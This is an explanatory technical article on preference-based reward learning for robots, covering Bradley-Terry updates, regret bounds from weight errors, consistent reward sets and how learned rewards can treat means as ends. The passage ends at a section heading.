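# Planning with objectives learned from a few human answers: how reward errors reach behaviour and how many questions are enough

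## How a robot learns an objective from a few answers and plans with it

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods in robotics and artificial intelligence for working out what a person wants a machine to do. The machine shows the person a few options, and the person picks the ones they like better. A learning algorithm uses those picks to infer a reward function, which is a rule that scores possible behaviours. The machine then plans by searching for the behaviour with the highest score, and carries it out. "Robot" here means any artificial agent that plans in this way, although most of the research concerns robot arms and simulated cars.

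Engineers turned to learned rewards because hand-written ones tend to go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites two examples from simulation: a robot meant to slide a block across a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for speed learned to spin in circles. People usually find it easier to demonstrate or pick out good behaviour than to write a formula for it. But their demonstrations and choices are ambiguous and noisy (Brown, 2025, *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*), so a system that relies on them should track its uncertainty about what the person meant.

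The reward function a robot infers differs, a little or a lot, from the one the person holds. This difference is called reward misspecification. The robot plans by picking the trajectory that scores best under the inferred function, which may be worse for the person than another trajectory it could have taken. Regret is the reward the person loses as a result, measured by their own reward function.

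### An arm, a cup of coffee, a laptop and a person

For example, a robot arm might carry a cup of coffee across a desk that has a laptop on it and a person sitting beside it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used this scene in simulation with a seven-jointed arm, and similar scenes recur in the literature.

A state fully describes the scene at one moment: the joint angles, the cup's position and tilt, and the positions of the laptop and the person. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions that takes the cup from its start to its goal. Each trajectory in Merker and colleagues' simulation has 21 snapshots.

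Hardly anyone has preferences about joint angles as such, so the designer picks a few features, which are measured properties of a trajectory that a person might care about. The coffee task has four:

- the horizontal distance from the laptop
- the horizontal distance from the person
- the height above the table
- how upright the cup stays

The computer measures each feature at every state and adds the values up along the trajectory. The result, φ(ξ), is a list of four numbers. The weights w are four more numbers, which give how much each feature counts, and the reward is the weighted sum:

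R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + w₃φ₃(ξ) + w₄φ₄(ξ)

A positive weight on the cup's distance from the laptop means the person wants the coffee kept away from it. Someone who worries that a dropped cup will break wants the arm to travel low, so their weight on height is negative. The simulated desk also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and the correct weight on the cup's distance from each is zero. The robot can compute the features φ for any trajectory, but it has to learn the weights w.

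The linear form fixes the trade-off between features. If distance from the laptop has twice the weight of distance from the person, ten extra centimetres from the laptop are worth twenty from the person, whether the cup is at the far end of the desk or right in front of the person's face. A designer can soften this with a different feature, such as one that counts only the time the cup spends within half a metre of the person. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) drops linearity and fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function, to the same kind of comparisons. The linear form is still standard when answers are scarce, because with four features the robot has only four numbers to learn.

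To plan, the robot only needs to learn the direction of the weight vector w, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how a person ranks trajectories. Most work on robots fixes the scale by requiring w to have length at most 1.

### One question, one answer, one update

A preference query shows the person two trajectories, A and B, and asks which they prefer. Under a linear reward everything that the answer can reveal depends on the difference between the two lists of features, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B). Someone who never made a mistake would choose A exactly when w · ψ is positive, and every answer would then rule out all the weights on one side of a plane. People do make mistakes, above all when the options are close. The robot therefore needs a choice model, an assumed probability of each answer given the reward. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active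 Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use the common one:

P(person picks A | w) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and its extension to choices among many trajectories is usually called the Boltzmann model. If the two trajectories have equal reward, the person picks each with probability 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, they pick A with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, with probability 0.95. Many versions multiply the rewards by a number β, the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person answers at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the trajectory with the higher reward.

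The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate w after an answer. The new probability is proportional to the old one times the probability that the choice model gives to that answer under w. The resulting distribution over reward functions is the posterior.

Suppose there are only two features, distance from the laptop and distance from the person, and the robot has narrowed the possible reward functions down to two that it considers equally likely. The laptop reward, w = (1, 0), counts only the first feature, and the person reward, w = (0, 1), counts only the second. Trajectory A has feature values (2, 1) and trajectory B has (1, 2), so ψ = (1, −1). A therefore scores 1 higher than B under the laptop reward and 1 lower under the person reward. The predicted answer is A with probability 0.73 under the laptop reward, and B with the same probability under the person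 reward.

The person picks A. The laptop reward gets 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365 and the person reward gets 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives the laptop reward a probability of 0.73. Each further A multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Three answers of A make the odds 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95, and five make them 148 to 1, a probability of 0.99. An answer of B divides the odds by the same factor, so A, A, B gives the same probabilities as a single A.

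The 0.99 assumes that all five answers agree, and with a person this noisy they usually won't. The same choice model gives the chance that all five agree, and the chance that the robot favours the wrong reward function because most of the answers were mistakes.

| Questions asked | Probability of the favoured reward if all answers agree | Chance that every answer fits the person's true reward | Chance that the robot favours the wrong reward |
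|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

After five questions, the robot still favors the wrong reward function about one time in eight. Comparing trajectories that differ more in reward helps a good deal. With a reward gap of 3 instead of 1, one answer shifts the odds as much as three agreeing answers did here.

Real weights vary continuously, so a program cannot store a probability for every candidate. It usually keeps a large sample of weight vectors drawn from the posterior and draws a new sample after each answer. Before they have any evidence, Palan and colleagues treat every w of length at most 1 as equally likely. The person may have already given demonstrations, which are trajectories they performed themselves as examples of good behaviour. The same rule applies to these, treating each demonstration as the option the person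 picked from everything the arm could have done.

### From the posterior to a plan

The simplest way to plan is to take one reward function from the posterior, typically the most probable, and treat it as true. This is a point estimate. In 2017 Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, did this with an arm that learned from pushes: a person who thought the mug was travelling too high simply pressed the arm down. In principle the robot should have planned with its whole distribution over weights. That problem was too hard to solve while the arm was moving, so they kept only the most probable weights, ŵ, and after each push the arm replanned by solving

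ξ* = the trajectory ξ that maximises ŵ · φ(ξ)

The shortcut ignores the robot's uncertainty, which can lead to a worse choice of plan in the two-reward example. After a single answer of A, the point estimate is the laptop reward and the robot follows trajectory A. Now add a third trajectory, C, which scores 1.8 on both features. The robot still chooses A, which scores 2 under the laptop reward. But there is a 27% chance that the person cares only about the distance from themselves, in which case A gives them 1 and B would have given them 2, a regret of 1. C has a regret of 0.2 under either reward function. The average regret is therefore 0.27 for A and 0.2 for C, so C is the better choice. After three matching answers, A is better because its average regret has dropped to about 0.05, while C's is still 0.2. Uncertainty-aware planning means choosing a plan by how it performs across the posterior,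 and there are several competing criteria for doing so.

An error in a learned weight can also have no visible effect until the surroundings change. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) had people teach a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block. When the arm learned from five demonstrations alone, the inferred reward in several cases put too much weight on avoiding the block. In a test layout where the block stood closer, the arm did not try to reach the goal. This was the correct plan under the learned reward, because the penalty for going near the block outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

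### Where the method came from

Asking people questions and fitting a numerical score to their choices comes from utility elicitation, first in decision analysis and later in computer science. Its practitioners wanted to recommend or decide something on a person's behalf, so they needed to know how that person traded one good against another. Some of them already used the choice model above, and Bıyık and colleagues cite Guo and Sanner (2010) and Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) among them.

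Robotics adopted learned rewards through inverse reinforcement learning, which took shape around 2000. This method starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the expert was roughly maximising, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for good behaviour under a given reward function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir introduced a Bayesian version, which returns a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one.

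Demonstrations on a real robot are awkward evidence of what someone wants, though, for two reasons given by Palan and colleagues. People struggle to steer an arm with many joints through a clumsy interface, so they often demonstrate something they didn't mean. Even a skilful demonstration can misstate what someone wants. Studies of driving found, for example, that people want their autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do.

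Comparisons avoid both problems, because the person only has to watch and choose. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied them to robots in the form that most later work builds on. Their program generated pairs of continuous trajectories for a simulated car, choosing each pair so that either answer would rule out as much as possible of the remaining space of weights. When a robot picks its questions by their expected usefulness, this is called active querying. They proved a bound on the number of rounds the method needs, found that it reached the desired reward faster than versions that did not choose their questions, and tested it with people. Palan and colleagues later used demonstrations to estimate the weights roughly, then comparisons to refine the estimate.

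### Why the questions are few

Each question takes up somebody's time. In the arm study by Bıyık and colleagues, each participant gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. The computer needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants waited about eleven minutes in total, and several complained. Palan and colleagues put the human time for teaching an arm one reaching task at around 30 minutes. A researcher can ask that of a volunteer, but it is a lot to ask of an everyday user, who may want the arm to do something else the next day.

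The robot learns little from each answer for the time it takes. A demonstration records what the person did at every moment of the task, whereas a comparison records one choice between two finished trajectories. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives this as the main weakness of comparisons. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, gives the example of a car at an intersection, where one trajectory speeds up, the other slows down, and the answer shows only which of the two the person prefers.

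*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that hands over a mug near a laptop and a person. The person may like, dislike or ignore each of five features, which gives 242 possible preferences, leaving out the case where the person ignores everything. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so seven error-free answers can distinguish at most 128 preferences, and telling all 242 apart would take at least eight, even with perfectly chosen questions. If each answer is right with probability 0.73, it carries only about 0.16 of a bit, and the minimum rises to roughly fifty. A robot can often plan well without telling all the preferences apart, because different weights may favour the same path, and this is one reason to hope that a handful of questions will be enough.

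People also cannot keep every aspect of a task in mind at once, as Merker and colleagues observe. Someone who teaches the coffee arm may guard the laptop carefully and pay little attention to how close the cup comes to the person. Asking people to compare options demands less attention, but still some, and a robot that chooses questions only by how far the answer would narrow the possibilities can make them harder to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that knows its owner wants to merge at somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. It splits the range in half and asks whether the owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1, two speeds the owner cannot tell apart.

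Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses comparisons to train large language models, often takes thousands of queries to learn one reward function, according to Hwang and colleagues. A robot like the coffee arm can learn from 10 or 20 only because a designer has already reduced the problem to a few features.

### Three ways for the learned reward to be wrong

Misspecification has three sources, and they respond very differently to further questions.

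Even when its features and choice model are sound, the robot may have too few answers, so the posterior still covers reward functions that favour different actions. In the two-reward example, the chance of favouring the wrong reward fell from 27% to 18% to 12% as the number of questions rose from one to three to five. More answers reliably shrink this error as long as the questions distinguish between the remaining candidates. A pair of trajectories that pass the person at the same distance, for instance, gives no information about the weight on that distance.

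The robot may lack a feature that the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants cups carried close to the table and a robot that has no feature for distance to the table. Keeping a full posterior does not help, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the reward functions the robot considers, even if none of them is right. Suppose that the low trajectories the coffee arm shows also pass farther from the laptop. When the person picks the low ones, the robot infers that they care about distance from the laptop, and each further answer of this kind makes it more certain of the wrong weights.

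The robot may also have a wrong model of how the person answers. If the error concerns only the amount of noise, it mostly affects the robot's confidence. Suppose the person in the two-reward example answers correctly 62% of the time and the robot assumes 73%. After five matching answers, the robot computes a probability of 0.99 for the reward they favour, when the correct value is 0.92. Selective attention is a more serious problem. Someone who cares about both distances but watches only the laptop while comparing will give answers that fit the laptop reward, and a robot that assumes full attention will conclude that the other distance does not matter to them. Asking again in the same way will not correct this, because the new answers will have the same bias.

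Varied answers can expose a missing feature, because eventually no setting of the weights will explain them all. Bobu and colleagues use this, but they concede that a robot can easily mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's input, and that it would need much more input to tell the difference. Giving the robot a longer list of features from the start makes a missing feature less likely, but the robot then has more weights to learn from the same few answers, which increases the error in those weights.

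## What theory says about errors in the objective and errors in behaviour

A robot that plans with slightly wrong weights may lose none, a little or a great deal of the reward the person cares about. Let w be the person's true weights and w′ the robot's estimate. The best plan under w is ξ*, but the robot follows ξ′, the best plan under w′. This loss, called regret, is the true reward of ξ* minus the true reward of ξ′.

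### A bound on regret

Call the difference between the feature totals of the two plans d, so that d = φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ′). With a linear reward,

regret = w · d

Now split w into the estimate and the error in the estimate:

regret = (w − w′) · d + w′ · d

The robot chose ξ′ because no other plan scores higher under w′. In particular ξ* does not, so w′ · d is zero or negative. Dropping that term can only make the right-hand side larger:

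regret ≤ (w − w′) · d

The product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives

regret ≤ ‖w − w′‖ × ‖φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ′)‖

The weight error ‖w − w′‖ measures how wrong the estimate is, and the feature distance ‖φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ′)‖ measures how different the robot's plan is from the one it should have followed. The bound holds if the true reward is linear in the robot's features and the planner finds the best plan for w′. If the planner falls short of that best plan by some amount, the bound grows by the same amount. The bound applies to any choice model and any number of questions.

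In the earlier two-reward example, trajectory A has features (2, 1) and B has (1, 2). The person cares only about the distance from themselves, w = (0, 1), but the robot has settled on the laptop reward, w′ = (1, 0), and follows A. The weight error and the feature distance are both √2, so the bound on regret is their product, 2. The actual regret is 1. The bound is 1 higher because it drops the term for A's lead over B under w′, which is 1 here.

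The product (w − w′) · d is the sum of two regrets, one for planning with w′ when w is true and one for planning with w when w′ is true. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses this sum to choose questions. The robot searches for two probable weight vectors for which the sum is large and shows the person the best plan for each.

Multiplying w′ by a positive number does not change the plan, so the bound holds for whichever scale brings w′ closest to w. If w has length 1 and the weight alignment α is positive, that closest distance is √(1 − α²), and

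regret ≤ √(1 − α²) × ‖φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ′)‖

| Weight alignment | Angle between the weights | Largest regret per unit of feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 |
| 0.98 | 11° | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 3° | 0.04 |

Even with an alignment of 0.98, regret can be as large as a fifth of the feature distance. When alignment is close to 1, halving this bound requires cutting the gap between the alignment and 1 to a quarter of its size.

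### What a larger choice of plans does

Useful answers tend to shrink the weight error, but they don't directly affect the feature distance, which depends on the plans available. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the robot has estimated (0.6, 0.4), and feature values are measured relative to a default path, so they can be negative.

| Plan | Feature values | Reward under the estimate | True reward |
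|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | (6, −3) | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| S | (10, −8) | 2.8 | 1.0 |

A planner that can find only P has no regret. One that also finds Q chooses it and has a regret of 0.5, and one that finds S as well has a regret of 1. The estimate is equally wrong in all three cases, but regret rises as the planner finds more plans. A wider search does not always increase regret, since a new plan may be better under both the true and the estimated weights. It can do so whenever the new plans trade a feature that the estimate undervalues for one that it overvalues.

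The sequence can continue without limit, with each further step of (4, −5) adding 0.4 to the estimated reward and subtracting 0.5 from the true reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, proved more generally that at any alignment below 1, regret has no upper limit across all possible tasks. This is compatible with the bound above because the theorem does not limit how far apart the feature totals of two plans can be.

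A particular task usually does limit them. Suppose the designer of the coffee arm scales each of its four features to lie between 0 and 1 at each of the 21 snapshots. Two trajectories can then be at most 42 apart, and at an alignment of 0.98 the regret is at most about 8.4. For a person with equal weights of length 1, rewards could range from 0 to 42, so this guarantee rules out a disaster but still permits a loss of about a fifth of the range. The trajectories the arm can reach will probably differ by much less.

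### Two equally good estimates that swap places

Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate the problem with a robot that drives at constant speed along paths made of arcs and straight lines and can vary how tightly it turns. The two features are the path's length and its accumulated squared jerk, a measure of discomfort. Both count as costs, so all the rewards are negative. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the two estimates err by the same amount in opposite directions.

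| Weights used for planning | Alignment | True reward, task 1 | Regret, task 1 | True reward, task 2 | Regret, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the true weights | 1 | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

In the first task the estimate (0.6, 0.4) costs more than six times as much as (0.4, 0.6). In the second task, which only moves the goal, it costs nothing and the other estimate is the worse one. (The paper prints a relative reward of .1 for (0.6, 0.4) in the second task. Relative reward compares the reward earned with the best available, and here the two are equal, so the figure should be 1.)

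The bound explains the difference. Both estimates have a weight error of 0.14, so a regret of 0.52 requires two paths whose features differ by at least about 3.7. The weights alone are not enough to predict whether the planner will switch between paths that far apart.

Tasks chosen to make a point may be unusual, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also generated tasks at random for three planning problems: a mobile robot among people, a simulated car, and an arm that serves drinks. For each problem they drew 100 random weight vectors, picked some as the true weights of simulated users, and treated all 100 as possible estimates. They repeated this until they had 1,000 combinations of user and task, and measured the Pearson correlation between two quantities, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

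| Planning problem | Features | Mean correlation, alignment with reward | Mean correlation, training reward with test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Simulated car | 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Arm serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The correlation between alignment and reward varied widely across individual combinations, from −0.39 to 0.96. In some tasks, nearly every estimate with an alignment above 0.5 earned close to the best reward, while in others, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 had a relative reward below 0.25 on a normalised scale.

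These estimates were random vectors rather than learned ones. A robot that had asked sensible questions would produce estimates clustered near the true weights, and a correlation over the whole range is weak evidence about that cluster. Small errors might still matter there, because in some tasks the reward rose most steeply at high alignments, where the square root in the bound also changes fastest.

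The other column of correlations concerns transfer between tasks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that an estimate can earn nearly all the available reward in a training task while its relative reward in some test task is arbitrarily close to zero. A training task tests the estimate only on the trade-offs that the task's own plans offer, which is why the error in Bıyık and colleagues' arm stayed hidden until the block was closer. Wilde and Alonso-Mora propose evaluating estimates by measuring reward in several test tasks, preferably difficult ones.

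### Wrong weights that give the right plan

The estimate (0.6, 0.4) had no regret in the second task because it led to a path as good as the best one. This is common because, when a planner chooses from a finite list of plans, nearly every plan it returns is optimal for a range of weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that this also happens with continuous motion. A robot going round an obstacle may take the tightest detour under many weights, and cross to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough.

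The consistent reward set of a plan ξ is the set of all weights under which that plan is optimal. A weight vector w belongs to it if

w · (φ(ξ) − φ(ζ)) ≥ 0 for every other available plan ζ

Each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through the origin. The consistent reward set is the cone where all these half-spaces overlap.

In the two-reward example, trajectories A, B and C have features (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.8, 1.8). A is at least as good as B if w₁ ≥ w₂, and at least as good as C if 0.2w₁ ≥ 0.8w₂, which means w₁ ≥ 4w₂. For positive weights the second condition implies the first, so A is optimal when w₁ ≥ 4w₂. By the same reasoning, B is optimal when w₂ ≥ 4w₁, and C is optimal in between. If the weights add up to 1, C is optimal for any weight on the laptop from 0.2 to 0.8.

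Someone with true weights (0.5, 0.5) therefore loses nothing if the robot estimates (0.79, 0.21), although the alignment is only 0.87. If the estimate shifts slightly to (0.81, 0.19), it crosses the border, so the robot switches from C to A and the true reward drops from 1.8 to 1.5.

Such a drop is at most the distance from the true weights to the border times the feature distance between the two plans. This follows from the derivation of the bound, with the border weights in place of w′, because the two plans tie at the border. When the true weights lie close to the border, the robot may switch plans after a tiny error, but it loses very little. With true weights of (0.79, 0.21), for example, choosing A instead of C lowers the true reward by 0.01. The motion still changes abruptly, which could matter to someone who cares about something the features leave out.

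Each error-free answer to a preference query also rules out a half-space of weights, and Wilde and colleagues call the weights that still fit all the answers the feasible set. A plan's consistent reward set contains the weights under which that plan is best. Once the feasible set lies entirely inside one plan's consistent reward set, the robot has the best plan for that task even if it is still unsure of the weights, so it can use the same half-spaces to test whether it has asked enough questions. A new task has different plans and therefore different consistent reward sets, so the same feasible set may span more than one of them.

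### When the learned reward treats means as ends

So far w′ could be wrong in any direction, but learning from comparisons can push it in a particular direction that leads to bad plans. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or may dislike vegetables and want to stay healthy. In the second case, the vegetables are a means to health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a learned reward with a small bonus for the means can lead to the worst available behaviour.

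Their example has three states, and the agent acts forever, aiming for the highest average reward per step.

- In the common state the reward is 0. Trying to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The middle state is a stepping stone with a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The goal state has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

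With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always moves on spends 15 steps out of 17 in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the goal. Its average reward is (−1 + 20)/17, or about 1.12, and no policy does better. The worst policy moves to the middle state and stays there, for an average of −1.

Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the middle state x instead of −1. Under this reward, always moving on earns (x + 20)/17 per step and staying in the middle state earns x. Staying earns more when x is above 1.25. At x = 1.2 the agent behaves perfectly, and at x = 1.3 it behaves as badly as possible. The true and learned rewards, treated as vectors of three numbers, have an alignment of 0.994 in the first case and 0.993 in the second.

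The regret bound still holds. The features here are the shares of time spent in each state. At x = 1.3 the weight error is 2.3 and the feature distance is about 1.29, so regret is at most their product, 2.97. The actual regret is 2.12. The agent can collect the reward of 20 only once in 17 steps on average, so every achievable average reward lies between −1 and 1.12. The weight error is larger than this whole range, though it is small compared with 20. Whether a reward error is small depends more on the differences between the available policies than on the largest reward.

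The general theorem uses the value of a state, which is the reward a person expects to follow from being there, relative to the long-run average. Marklund and colleagues consider learned rewards that mix a share 1 − β of the true reward with a share β of this value. For any fixed β above zero, the agent's best policy under the mixture is the worst policy under the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. A β of about 13% is enough when M = 20 and ε = 1/15, and about 1.5% is enough when M = 200 and ε = 1/100.

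Such mixtures can arise from ordinary comparisons. Suppose people judge an unfinished trajectory by the reward so far plus the value of the state where it ends, while the learning algorithm assumes that they judge only the reward so far. If each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns the value function, up to a constant. In the three-state example, this again produces the worst policy when ε is small and M is more than slightly above 1. Longer fragments give a mixture of reward and value.

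Marklund and colleagues prove the harm only for their three-state example. They expect it wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit while unrewarding stepping stones are easy to revisit. Their closest real case is from a 2018 Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge and never fetched the key. The coffee arm should be less exposed, because its user compares whole trajectories that end at the goal, which leave little future reward to anticipate. The risk should be greater for a robot that asks about short clips of a long task.

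### What comparisons can recover

If people answer in ways the choice model does not allow for, what does the robot learn? Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the data and make no assumption that a reward function produced it. For each pair of options, comparison data determine the probability that people prefer one to the other when shown both. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these probabilities only if every option has some positive number h such that

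odds of preferring A to B = h(A) / h(B)

The odds then have to multiply along a chain. Suppose people prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four. Both odds are 3 to 1, so the odds of A over C have to be 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If people prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no reward function fits all three numbers under this choice model. That could easily happen if different pairs draw people's attention to different features.

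The model is guaranteed to fit the answers if, in each situation, the preferred and rejected options are generated independently of each other. The options are not independent when someone writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. Independence is not necessary, however, so a robot that picks both trajectories itself can still collect answers that the model fits.

When no reward fits, the algorithm still returns one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with enough data it converges to the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are, on average, closest to the real ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). The average weights each pair by how often it came up, so a different selection of questions may lead to a different reward, even with the same person and unlimited answers.

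They checked this in simulation by altering the choice probabilities so that no reward could fit them exactly, while keeping the closest-fitting reward the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the algorithm had approached the same reward as it did with unaltered data. Its predicted choice probabilities were off by 0.066 on average, compared with 0.028 when a perfect fit existed.

When the model does fit the data, two quantities determine how fast the error shrinks. The first is the margin, which is the difference in true reward between two options. With a larger margin, the estimate can contain more error before it ranks the pair wrongly. The second is connectivity, which describes how well the comparisons cover the differences that matter later. With a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features, which measures how much the compared pairs vary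 in the direction where they vary least. The bound on the squared error in reward differences is inversely proportional to the connectivity. For instance, if no question varies the distance from the person, the connectivity is zero and the bound is useless.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four language-model datasets and tested all of them on answers from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

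| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, but HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and was slightly less accurate. Four datasets are too few to say how much each quantity contributes. The theorem also has unspecified constants, so it does not show whether ten answers are enough for an arm with four features.

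Accuracy at ranking pairs also doesn't determine regret. A robot is most likely to misrank pairs with nearly equal rewards, and choosing the wrong option in such a pair loses little reward. But a single misranked pair can cause high regret if it includes the plan that the robot ends up following.

### When no candidate reward is right

A robot that lacks a feature may have no correct reward function among its candidates. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for one-shot decisions, where a learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. The learner's data are noisy numerical rewards rather than human choices.

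In one example, an agent faces two situations with two possible actions, and rewards go up to 1. Action 1 is better than action 2 by 1/8 in both situations. One situation adds a bonus of 3/4 whatever the agent does, and action 2 appears in the data mostly in that situation. The learner has two candidate reward functions, neither of which can represent the bonus. The first ranks the actions correctly. The second credits action 2 with most of the bonus and so ranks them the wrong way round, but it predicts the observed rewards better, with a mean squared error of 0.11 compared with 0.28 for the first. A learner that fits the rewards directly therefore chooses the second candidate and loses 1/8 on every decision. More data make this mistake more likely, and with 100 sampled situations its probability is already above 99.9%.

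Fitting the differences between actions in the same situation solves the problem, because the bonus cancels. This should help when learning from comparisons, though Lee and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to Bradley-Terry choices. A missing feature that is the same for both options, such as the lighting in the room, should do no harm if it adds the same amount to each, but one that differs between them, such as the height of the cup, does not cancel.

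To get from prediction error to regret, Lee and colleagues use the same device as the bound at the start: they add and subtract the estimated reward and drop the term that the learner's own choice makes zero or negative. What remains is the prediction error at two actions, the best one and the chosen one. The typical error over the whole dataset may be much smaller than the error at those two. If an action makes up 1% of the data in some situation, the error there can be about ten times the typical error in that situation. The resulting bound is

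regret ≤ 2 × √(C − 1) × γ

where γ is the typical (root mean square) error in the estimated differences between actions. The coverage coefficient C is large if the data rarely contain an action that one of the candidate rewards would choose. Planning seeks out whatever the estimate rates most highly, and if the data hardly cover it, a low average error offers little protection.

Could a cleverer learner avoid the loss? In the worst case it could not. Let ε now stand for the mean squared error of the best candidate reward, R for the largest possible reward, K for the number of candidates and N for the number of observations. Lee and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least

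(1/48) × ( √(C × ε) + R × √(C × log₂K / N) )

The term with N shrinks as data accumulate, but the term √(C × ε) does not. With R = 1, C = 2, ε = 0.01 and 1,024 candidates, the two terms are equal at 1,000 observations. Beyond that, the poor quality of the candidates matters more than the shortage of data.

The guaranteed loss in that case is only about 0.006, because of the factor 1/48, so the formula is more useful for showing what regret depends on than for estimating its size. The worst-case problem also changes with N, since it may need more distinct situations as the data grow. The theorem shows that no method is safe on every problem at any given amount of data, but not that every learner with a missing feature keeps losing reward on one fixed task.

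## What theory says about planning while unsure of the objective

A robot with a posterior over reward functions still needs a rule for choosing one plan. The usual rules can select different plans even when there are only two plans and two candidate reward functions.

### When one average reward function is enough

The simplest rule scores each plan by its expected reward, meaning its average reward over the posterior. If the reward is linear, the robot only has to average the weights:

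E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

The plan with the highest expected reward is therefore the best plan for the posterior mean, E[w]. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved the same for Markov decision processes, the standard model of tasks in which actions have uncertain effects and rewards add up over time. The same argument works there because the total reward of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards in the individual states. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the result for a general distribution over reward functions. If the reward is not linear in its parameters, as in a neural network, the robot has to average the rewards rather than the parameters.

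A plan's expected regret is the best reward achievable under each candidate objective, averaged over the candidates, minus the plan's expected reward. That average is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest expected reward also has the lowest expected regret. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this fact in one of its proofs.

In the earlier two-reward example, the mean weights after one answer of A are (0.73, 0.27). Under these weights, trajectory A scores 1.73, B scores 1.27 and C scores 1.8, so the robot picks C, whereas it had picked A using the point estimate. The mean weight vector alone was enough to find the better plan. Ramachandran and Amir point out that the posterior often has several peaks, in which case the mean represents it better than the highest peak does.

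Averaging gives longer weight vectors more influence. Tripling the length of the person reward, at the same probabilities, would change the mean from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.73, 0.81). The choice model can supply a length because it treats more consistent answers as a sign that someone cares more, though that person may just be more careful.

The equivalence also assumes that the robot learns nothing more before it commits. If it can ask a question first, the mean is no longer a sufficient summary.

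### A short path, a detour and five ways to choose

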